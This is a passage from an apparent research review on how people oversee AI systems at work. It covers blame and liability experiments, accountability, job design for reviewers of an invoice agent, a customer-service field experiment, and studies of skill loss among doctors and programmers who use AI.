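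Unlike the other two experiments, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) distinguishes between ordinary and unusual advice. It tested 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany, and included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. In the story, an AI recommends either the standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, the physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

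| Average rating | US laypeople | German laypeople | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose advised, physician accepts | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose advised, physician rejects | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose advised, physician accepts | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose advised, physician rejects | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious typo.) A physician who rejected standard advice did worst in all three groups, having departed from both the AI and normal practice. When the advice was unusual, accepting or rejecting it made little difference. Tacconelli and colleagues call the two choices equivalent, which is well supported for the laypeople. For the physicians, the data are still consistent with a gap of up to 0.67 points, nearly as large as the 0.72-point advantage of accepting standard advice over rejecting it.

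These are ratings of reasonableness, not verdicts, and all the averages are above the middle of the scale. Still, they suggest that a person who fears blame is safest agreeing with an AI whenever its recommendation looks normal, as an invoice agent's mistakes usually do.

Of 20 health professionals interviewed for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI, and two expected AI tools to help them justify their decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article in which Sokol reports that the body handling negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The review endorses Sokol's advice that clinicians should write down why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, and that "the system produced it" should not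 count as a reason.

### When having to answer makes people think

Fear of blame can also make people more careful. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Sometimes the aid failed to report a problem, and sometimes it recommended an action that more reliable instruments contradicted. Participants who knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer mistakes in these cases.

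Professional pilots responded differently in an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998). Telling them they would be accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but conscientiousness might well explain all three without one causing another.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. In the exceptions, people know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision. They respect the person they will answer to but do not know that person's views, and they feel no pressure to defend something they have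 already said or done.

An experiment in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) shows why these features matter. The researchers asked 325 people for their opinions on four disputed policies, including capital punishment. Some expected their answers to stay confidential, while others expected to justify them to a liberal, a conservative, or someone whose views they did not know. Half wrote down their thoughts before taking a position and half afterwards.

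People who knew the other person's views shifted their own towards them. People who did not know those views, and had not yet taken a position, thought about the issues in more complicated ways and tried to anticipate objections. Those who had already taken a position spent their effort defending it.

A reviewer at the wholesaler could react in any of these ways. If her manager has told the board how well the agent performs, she knows which answer will please him. If he asks her in May why she approved a duplicate in March, she will probably try to justify the approval. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, similarly found that accountability sometimes led them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

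To get the useful kind of accountability, the wholesaler could announce that each month somebody from another department will pick ten decisions at random and ask the reviewers to explain them. The ten should include approvals as well as overrides, because if only overrides need explaining, reviewers can avoid the conversation by approving. The person asking should have no known stake in the agent's success.

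### Answering for the process and for the outcome

A firm can judge a reviewer by her methods and effort, which is called process accountability, or only by whether her decisions were right, which is called outcome accountability.

Many psychologists have preferred process accountability to outcome accountability, because pressure for results can make people anxious and stubborn. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared the two in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. More than a thousand volunteers spent ten months forecasting world events, with up to 137 questions such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to be accountable for process, outcome, both or neither.

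Forecasters who were held accountable were more accurate than those who were not. Those accountable for their outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for their process, and the gap grew over time. Chang and colleagues had expected outcome accountability to do better because, they reasoned, people who must follow standard practice experiment less when circumstances change. But forecasters accountable for their process wrote explanations that helped other people more. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group.

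Reviewers often never learn whether an invoice was wrong, whereas forecasters eventually learn whether the event they predicted happened. Reviewers' results also reveal less about their work when errors are rare. If 100 flagged invoices contain 14 errors on average, a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors misses 1.4, while one who catches 40 per cent misses 8.4. The firm can easily tell the two apart if somebody later finds those errors. If 100 unflagged invoices contain about 0.7 errors on average, the two reviewers miss about 0.07 and 0.4, and the careless one has a two in three chance of missing none. For unflagged invoices, the firm would learn more by asking the reviewer which documents she compared.

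Both outcome and process accountability are open to abuse. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe how managers at the food company Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying for services in advance, at a cost to the company. Process accountability can become paperwork done to impress superiors. For example, reviewers may tick a "delivery note compared" box on every invoice, whether or not they made the comparison.

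Tetlock and Mellers also warn that no amount of pressure can prevent mistakes when the evidence is ambiguous. It may only change which mistakes people make. Suppose the head of accounts is furious about an expensive duplicate, and her reviewers start to hold every invoice that looks slightly odd. The catch rate will rise, even though the reviewers are no better at telling a wrong invoice from a right one. This is another reason for the wholesaler to count needless holds.

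### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term alludes to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a well-documented workplace example. A self-driving test car that Uber was developing struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking during automated driving and reduced the crew from two people to one. The NTSB also criticised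 Uber for doing too little about operators' complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The same case supports the main reply to Elish. The NTSB found that the operator had been looking at her phone, and that she would probably have had time to avoid or soften the collision if she had been watching the road. If operators never had to answer for a crash, they would have one less reason to watch.

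Blame can do some good if the person could have acted differently. The wholesaler's head of accounts approves 8,400 invoices each month without having time to check them, and they will contain about 168 errors. Punishing her for one of these only teaches her to refuse to sign. When an error is found, the firm should ask whether a careful reviewer with the same time and documents would have caught it. If so, the reviewer should explain the miss; otherwise, whoever set the workload should.

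Onlookers may not make this distinction unprompted. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign blame when an AI cannot bear it. They gave 199 Americans two stories each about harm involving generative AI, such as a system that deleted a company's data. Participants divided the fault in percentages among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault at least once. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked everyone to divide it again.

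One participant at first gave 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The deployer would have had 55 per cent if it had taken over the AI's share, but the participant cut the deployer's share to 30 and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, part of its share moved to the user, the victim or both. Much of this could come from people enlarging every remaining share in proportion, but in 26 answers the user or the victim received more than a proportional increase would have given them.

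Some of these shifts may be ordinary inconsistency, since Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI listed both times. The user in the stories also resembles the clerk who starts the wholesaler's agent more than the reviewer who checks it. A person who follows an AI's advice may also be held slightly more responsible than one who follows a colleague's. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants shifted a little less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one, though they punished the person who took the advice equally in both cases.

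### What overrides are worth

Whether a firm loses something when blame discourages overrides, as assumed so far, depends on how good the overrides are. Most of the field evidence is about older algorithms that produced scores or forecasts.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while a better-rated one went without a job. A manager who made exceptions only because of extra knowledge, such as a good impression at an interview, should hire better workers than one who simply followed the test.

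Across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. Early departures matter in this business because half of new workers leave within 99 days and the first weeks are paid training. In the firms that measured output, the exceptions did not bring in more productive workers either. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. However, they could not see job offers, so a manager whose top-rated applicants had all turned the job down would look like one who had ignored them. They also compared managers who chose to make more or fewer exceptions, rather than assigning discretion at random.

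In a retail experiment, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a seller of car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven stocking tool. The overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6 per cent on average, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing, where past data are a poor guide. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies and found that large manual adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. People probably make large changes when they know something specific, such as the date of a promotion, and small ones because they feel obliged to contribute.

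Newer work points to large differences in how well individuals override algorithms. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the American bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent did better. A firm that gives every reviewer the same freedom to override will give some too much and others too little.

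The value of an override depends on what each kind of mistake costs, so the results do not carry over directly to invoices. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were right in about 8 of every 26 overrides, which is a bad record if both kinds of mistake count equally. At the wholesaler, a wrong payment costs 500 dollars and a needless hold costs 50. With the same record, 8 justified holds would save 4,000 dollars and 18 needless ones would cost 900. At those costs, holding payments is worthwhile as long as more than one hold in eleven is justified.

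The wholesaler can measure this quite easily, since a call to the supplier usually settles who was right. It should be suspicious of a success rate close to 100 per cent as well as a very low one. A rate near 100 per cent may mean that errors are obvious once somebody looks, or that reviewers hold a payment only when they are certain and approve the doubtful ones. To find out which, the head of accounts could ask reviewers to mark the approvals they felt unsure about, promise not to hold the marks against them, and have somebody phone the suppliers about a sample of those invoices.

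## What job is left for the reviewer

Job design is a firm's decision about the tasks, powers, time and pay that go with a job. The wholesaler can design its reviewers' job in at least three ways. A full-time checker goes through the agent's work whether or not anything looks wrong. An exception handler sees only the invoices that the firm's rules flag. A specialist handles some exceptions but still does part of the underlying work, such as entering complicated invoices by hand or settling disputes with suppliers.

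| | Full-time checker | Exception handler | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical day | 80 invoices of any kind | 80 flagged invoices | 40 flagged invoices and half a day of other accounts work |
| Errors among them | 1.6 | 11.2 | 5.6 |
| Variety | Low | Higher, but few easy cases | Highest |
| Control | Can reject an invoice | Decides the case, but not when it arrives | Decides the case and can plan the other work |
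| Time pressure | Steady, set by a quota | High when exceptions bunch together | Lower, if the other work can wait |
| Feedback | Rare, because little is wrong | Frequent, if somebody calls the supplier | Frequent, and from the specialist's own work too |
| Likely catch rate | Lowest | Higher, but only on flagged invoices | Perhaps highest, but unmeasured |

The full-time checker's low catch rate has the most evidence behind it, including the experiments on rare targets. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025), a review, also cites research showing that as automation increases, routine performance improves but people become much worse at monitoring and responding to failures. If full-time checkers missed 35 per cent of errors, they would find 130 of the wholesaler's 200 monthly errors in 1,000 hours of work. Exception handlers who caught 90 per cent of the errors in flagged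 invoices would find almost as many, 126, in 100 hours.

They might not reach 90 per cent, because flagged cases are often harder. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) looked at clinicians working with an AI that withheld some of its predictions. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians more often missed problems that were there (false negatives).

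The specialist's catch rate is a guess, based on the idea that someone who still enters invoices will probably recognise a strange one. A later section covers how people lose such skills. The time pressure entries follow from the queueing model, and the feedback entries are based on reasoning rather than measurement.

### What people say about checking an AI's work

Two studies asked people what the job was like. Both used SMART, a work psychology model in which good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery, leaves them some autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands.

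*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 12 people with grading experience, half from computer science and half from psychology, who worked in four groups of three. Each group met for two two-hour sessions. In the first, participants had 20 minutes to check the marks an AI had given to 82 test answers.

Most of them began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. All four groups later judged this inefficient, and some participants said they felt bored, tired or useless. The set-up made these reactions likely, since participants had only 20 minutes, or 15 seconds per answer. But one participant said the layout of the answers brought back old grading habits. The same could happen to an accounts clerk who becomes a reviewer.

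Participants preferred to focus on answers where a check might matter, such as those given no marks or full marks. One participant, who aimed to keep students from failing because of an AI error, had a better experience than the rest of the group.

In the second session, the groups designed screens on paper. All added ways to sort or group the answers. Two left out the button for accepting or rejecting each test, so that users would not feel they had to grade them all. One added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues. Another made the AI a penguin that danced when an answer was good, though Faas and colleagues warn that human or animal features may bias the person checking.

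Based on its results, the study lists twelve points for designers to consider, such as how to vary the skills a reviewer uses and how to show what a correction has achieved. Nobody tested the designs, which existed only on paper, and the study did not report how many wrong marks people caught. Leaving out the accept button might suit an audit of invoices the wholesaler has already paid, but not payments that need approval first.

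The follow-up study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), put some of these ideas into practice. It followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to review at least five student conversations with an AI learning assistant each week and write down how the assistant should have behaved. Their job resembled the specialist's in that reviewing was only part of it.

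The researchers sat in on 12 weekly meetings, held workshops after 6 and 12 weeks and gave out four questionnaires. The tutors found the workload manageable and had enough freedom. But they found the reviews repetitive, felt cut off from the students and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. One tutor said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes.

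| Change | Tutors' response |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing conversations, for example by length | Among the most valued; made the work more stimulating |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Among the most valued; created a sense of community |
| An inbox with comments on the tutors' feedback | Welcome, but they wanted comments more often |
| A single update of the assistant, based on their feedback | Welcome, but they wanted continuous updates |
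| A way to save conversations for later | Little discussed; one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Little discussed; students could not reply |

Afterwards, seven of the eight tutors gave higher ratings for mastery. Seven also rated the work the same or lower for connecting them with other people, although they had praised the sharing page. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page made them notice what had been missing. The study had eight participants, about three weeks of use and no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the changes from that of the approaching end of term. It also didn't measure whether the tutors became better at finding the assistant's mistakes.

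The tutors disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and one noticed having criticised it for opposite things in different conversations. An interface can reveal such disagreements, but someone with authority has to settle them. At the wholesaler, one reviewer might hold an invoice over a 2-dollar rounding difference that another would let through. The agent's owner should decide which is right, and could also tell reviewers what happened to the payments they held.

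### When the routine contacts disappear

Firms often automate simple customer enquiries first, so customer service offers some of the best field evidence on what happens to the remaining work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in August 2024 on Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. It covered 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly chose 302 workers to supervise an AI agent for 17 days. The agent answered standard enquiries, and the workers took over when it failed and answered all other enquiries themselves. The other 345 handled all enquiries without the agent.

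The workers with an agent did slightly better on the enquiries they still handled alone. Customers rated these chats 0.09 points higher on a five-point scale, and the chats were about 2 per cent shorter. Workers switched to other customers less often during these chats, so they seem to have used the time the agent saved to concentrate. On the standard enquiries, chats became about 15 per cent shorter but ratings fell by 0.41 points. Across all enquiries, service became about 3 per cent faster, with no significant change in ratings or in how often customers came back with the same problem.

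Wang and colleagues then compared the agent's chats with similar chats that people handled from the start. The changes in length below are recalculated because the paper reports large logarithmic coefficients as if they were percentages.

| How the agent's chat went | Share of chats | Length | Rating | Customers who came back within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem the agent couldn't solve, and a person took over | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
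| Software detected a frustrated customer, and a person took over | 9% | +50% | –0.93 | +6 points |
| The worker took over before any alert | 12% | +10% | –0.52 | –3 points (borderline) |
| Nobody took over | 35% | –48% | –0.86 | No clear change |

Workers could rescue a chat when the agent had reached its technical limits, though it took longer. They did much worse once the customer was frustrated. In those chats they sent about 9 messages on average, compared with 10 after a technical failure, and did less to seek information or offer solutions, though they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues think the workers made less effort because the chats seemed beyond repair, and that taking over earlier would help.

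That may be right, but this part of the evidence is weaker than the randomised comparison. The software picked out these chats because the customer was frustrated, while customers in the matching chats may have been calm. So some of the gap in ratings would exist without any AI. The frustration alerts also tended to come late in the chat, when there may have been less left to say.

The experiment shows a benefit of mixing supervision with ordinary work, but it does not show what happens when only hard cases remain. The agent could take fewer than 10 per cent of enquiries, so workers kept most of their usual contacts. Wang and colleagues discuss, but did not test, a team that would only supervise agents. Such a team might notice trouble sooner, but it would face frustrated customers all day and could lose touch with ordinary service work.

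The evidence is less rigorous for call centres that have automated more of their routine work. Lee (2026), in *S. Korea: Study finds AI introduction has worsened conditions*, describes a survey of 168 South Korean call centre workers by a trade union federation's research institute. Workers reported an average of 10.08 complaints a day after AI was introduced, up from 8.55, and 60.8 per cent said their working conditions had worsened. The survey was small, included call centres without AI, and relied on workers' own reports.

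In The Korea Times' *When AI fails, women in Korea are left to pick up the pieces* (2026), a bank's customer service representative estimates that customers show irritation about three times as often as they did before chatbots and voice systems took over routine enquiries. Many have already spent a long time with the automated system, and once they reach a person, they are reluctant to hang up in case they can't get through again. Since last month, customers' own AI assistants have started to call as well. One offered to verify its user's identity, and when the representative explained that this was impossible, it asked her to call the user.

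Ian Jacobs, an industry analyst, argues in destinationCRM's *Bots Get Agency, You Get Monitored* that workers also lose the easy tasks that used to give them breathing room. This is plausible, but he offers no data. The Korean accounts suggest that the strain comes instead from customers angered by the automated system itself. Giving workers a few easy calls would not solve that, but letting callers reach a person sooner might.

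### Why a firm may stop paying for care

A firm may know that a more responsible job produces better work and still not offer it. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) explains how AI could lead to this. In its model, a worker can be careful, which always produces a good result, or do merely acceptable work, which produces a good result with probability q. A good result is worth y to the firm and a bad one is worth nothing. The firm sees the result but not the effort, and pay cannot fall below zero.

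Let C be the cost to the worker of being careful, S the cost of acceptable work, and u what the worker could gain elsewhere. If the firm settles for acceptable work, it pays a flat wage of u + S. If it wants careful work, it pays only for good results, and the payment must be at least

max{(C − S)/(1 − q), u + C}.

Paying u + C is enough to keep the worker from leaving. The other expression is the payment needed to keep the worker careful. A worker who cuts corners saves C − S in effort but loses the payment only with probability 1 − q, so the payment has to be several times the effort saved.

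Suppose a good result is worth 100, acceptable work produces a good result 80 per cent of the time, and the worker could gain 5 elsewhere. Suppose also that AI lowers the cost of careful work from 12 to 11 and the cost of acceptable work from 8 to 2.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pay needed for careful work | 20 | 45 |
| Firm's profit from careful work | 80 | 55 |
| Pay needed for acceptable work | 13 | 7 |
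| Firm's average profit from acceptable work | 67 | 73 |
| Job the firm offers | Careful | Acceptable |
| Worker's pay minus cost of effort | 8 | 5 |

AI has made both kinds of work easier, yet the firm's profit falls from 80 to 73 and the worker's gain from 8 to 5. With AI, careful work would create total value of 100 − 11 = 89, while acceptable work creates only 80 − 2 = 78. The firm still chooses acceptable work because it would have to pay the worker 45 for careful work.

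The result depends on AI lowering the cost of acceptable work by more than the cost of careful work. If it lowered both by 6, the firm would still pay 20 for careful work and earn 80, and the worker's gain would rise to 14. The result also depends on the firm being unable to observe effort. If the firm could observe effort, it would pay 16 for careful work with AI and earn 84.

Both sides lose when the worker uses AI, but the old contract still gives the worker a reason to use it. That contract pays 20 for a good result, and a worker who uses AI gains 14 on average by doing acceptable work and only 9 by being careful. The worker therefore cuts corners, and the firm's profit drops to 64. The firm does better by switching to the flat wage of 7, which leaves the worker worse off than before AI.

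This explanation fits chatbots that employees use without telling their employer, but the wholesaler chose its invoice agent itself and could reject one that lowered its profits. However, Fahn and colleagues also find cases in which the firm gains and workers lose, which would give a firm reason to adopt the agent. They show that firms are more likely to keep the careful job when workers have good alternatives. In the example, if the worker could gain 25 elsewhere, even acceptable work would cost the firm 27, so the firm would do better to pay 45 for careful work.

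Fahn and colleagues support their main assumption with studies of tasks such as writing and customer support, in which AI helped weaker workers most, but they do not test whether firms have redesigned jobs as the model predicts. The assumption seems reasonable for a reviewer who can approve invoices without reading them and be right 98 per cent of the time. But some tools, such as a side-by-side display of the documents, make careful work easier instead. If such a tool cut the cost of careful work in the example from 11 to 5, the firm could get careful work for 15 and earn 85, more than it earned before AI.

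### What the firm can change

The wholesaler controls several features of the reviewer's job. The table marks a feature as untested if neither the Alibaba experiment nor the two studies based on SMART varied it.

| Feature | What the wholesaler could do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | Let reviewers choose among invoices that are equally urgent, and add some with known errors | Partly tested: tutors valued choosing, and added targets helped people find rare ones in laboratory searches |
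| Rotation | Have two clerks take turns with the exceptions | Untested |
| Limit on agents per person | Set a maximum based on minutes of review work created per hour | Untested; the case for it rests on queueing calculations |
| Protected time | Reserve hours for difficult cases, with no new ones arriving | Untested |
| Power to stop the agent | Let reviewers halt a batch without asking IT | Partly tested: Alibaba's workers could take over chats early, with better results than after an alert about frustration, but the comparison was not randomised |
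| A say for staff | Ask reviewers which changes they need, and try them out | Partly tested: tutors welcomed most of the changes based on their concerns, but there was no comparison group |

Some of these changes can work against each other. If reviewers can choose their invoices freely, the dull or unpleasant ones will pile up, so the wholesaler should limit the choice to invoices of similar urgency and set a deadline for each one. When one reviewer has protected time, another has to cover the queue. The wholesaler's exceptions take about 5 hours per working day, so two clerks could each spend two and a half hours a day on them and the rest of the day on other accounts work.

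Giving staff a say is probably the cheapest change, but it may be rare. In the survey Lee describes, only 1.5 per cent of respondents said management had consulted workers' representatives before introducing AI. Firms have less choice in some countries. Fahn and colleagues note that German works councils, which represent employees within a firm, have legal rights to consultation and joint decisions over workplace technology.

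The wholesaler could run its own test of rotation. Half of its reviewers could handle exceptions all day for two months and then for half of each day for another two, while the rest followed the opposite order. The firm could use seeded errors to compare their catch rates under the two arrangements. It would need about 200 seeded errors under each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 80 to 90 per cent. It should also ask the reviewers which arrangement they prefer, since a small gain in the catch rate might not be worth having if the most experienced reviewers leave.

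## How reviewers gain and lose the skill to judge AI work

The wholesaler's most experienced reviewers learned about invoices by spending years entering amounts, chasing missing delivery notes and arguing with suppliers before the agent took over. They now use that knowledge to check its work. A clerk who joins next year may never process an invoice without the agent.

A reviewer needs to be able to do the task herself (here, matching an invoice to its order and delivery note), spot errors in work that already looks finished, and know when to trust the agent. People can have one of these skills without the others. An accountant with twenty years' experience knows nothing about the agent's weaknesses on her first day with it, and what she learns may be out of date once the software supplier replaces the model. Most research measures how well people do a task alone, which is only indirect evidence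 of how well they catch an AI's errors.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument about skill loss appears in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which considers industrial plants where automatic controls handle normal running and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. A practised operator brings the process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Operators who only watch the controls get no practice, so after some years an expert may perform like a novice. But when operators have to take over, the problem is usually out of the ordinary and demands more skill than normal running.

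Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it. They come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching alone is a poor substitute. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Calling a supervisor does not help if the supervisor is out of practice too. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may therefore need the most spending on training.

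The argument rests more on reasoning than on measurement, and only part of it applies to an office. An invoice reviewer has time to look things up, so she does not need an operator's timing. But she still has to remember how part deliveries and credit notes work, and she will get less practice if the agent handles nearly all of them.

### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool to spot growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool was introduced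 with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The drop of 6 percentage points is statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points) and remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

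But this was a before-and-after comparison, and AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The centres that found the most adenomas at first also had the largest falls, as would be expected if some of their early results were due to luck.

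The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, a lower rate than without AI a few months earlier, although the difference is not statistically significant after adjustment. In earlier randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Either the patients or the working conditions had changed, or the doctors had become less attentive and AI only partly made up for it.

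Even if AI caused the drop, three months seems a short time for doctors averaging almost 28 years' experience to lose a fifth of their ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused when it is off. That would be a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill, and a firm would need a different remedy.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 millimetres across.

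| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

The inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant, but their later rate was no better than their first once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, so they had neither gained nor lost skill overall.

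Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any harm may disappear once people stop using it. That would not reassure a firm that plans to keep its agent. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from AI, so they may have hardly relied on it and had little to lose from using it. The trial is also too small to rule out a real loss, since its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent.

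A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, resembles the Polish one more closely. As Pedersen and colleagues describe it, detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, but ordinary learning over the study's three years could have hidden a loss. The three studies give good reason to worry that experienced staff lose skill, but they don't establish that this happens.

### Learning a new skill with AI

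The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers can randomly assign them to work with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment connected with Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. All of them knew the programming language Python, but none had used Trio. Half could ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

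According to Anthropic's summary, the programmers with AI scored an average of 50 per cent on the quiz, while those without it scored 67 per cent. (The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, but also gives the figure as 17.) A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.01). The AI group was also not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

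The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails), the part of the quiz closest to checking an agent's work. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. The gap was smallest for reading code, which both groups had done.

The researchers also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

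| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
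| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who tried to understand the work scored about as well as those without AI, or better. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more capable or curious ones may simply have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much people remembered in the longer term. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because an agent's user doesn't even have to work out what to ask.

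Larger studies in education have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students, in which access to a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on mathematics practice by 48 per cent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 per cent. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combines ten studies of programming students. Students who had learned with AI did 0.76 standard deviations better than those who had learned without it if they could also use AI in the exam. If they couldn't, they did 0.06 standard deviations worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On average, the programming students seem to have learned about as much with AI as without it.

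AI can also help people build a skill when they do the work themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised communicating with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the qualities measured, a very large effect. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained in colonoscopy with AI did better in their later independent work than doctors who trained without it. That study covered only six doctors and looked back at existing records, so differences between individuals could explain the result.

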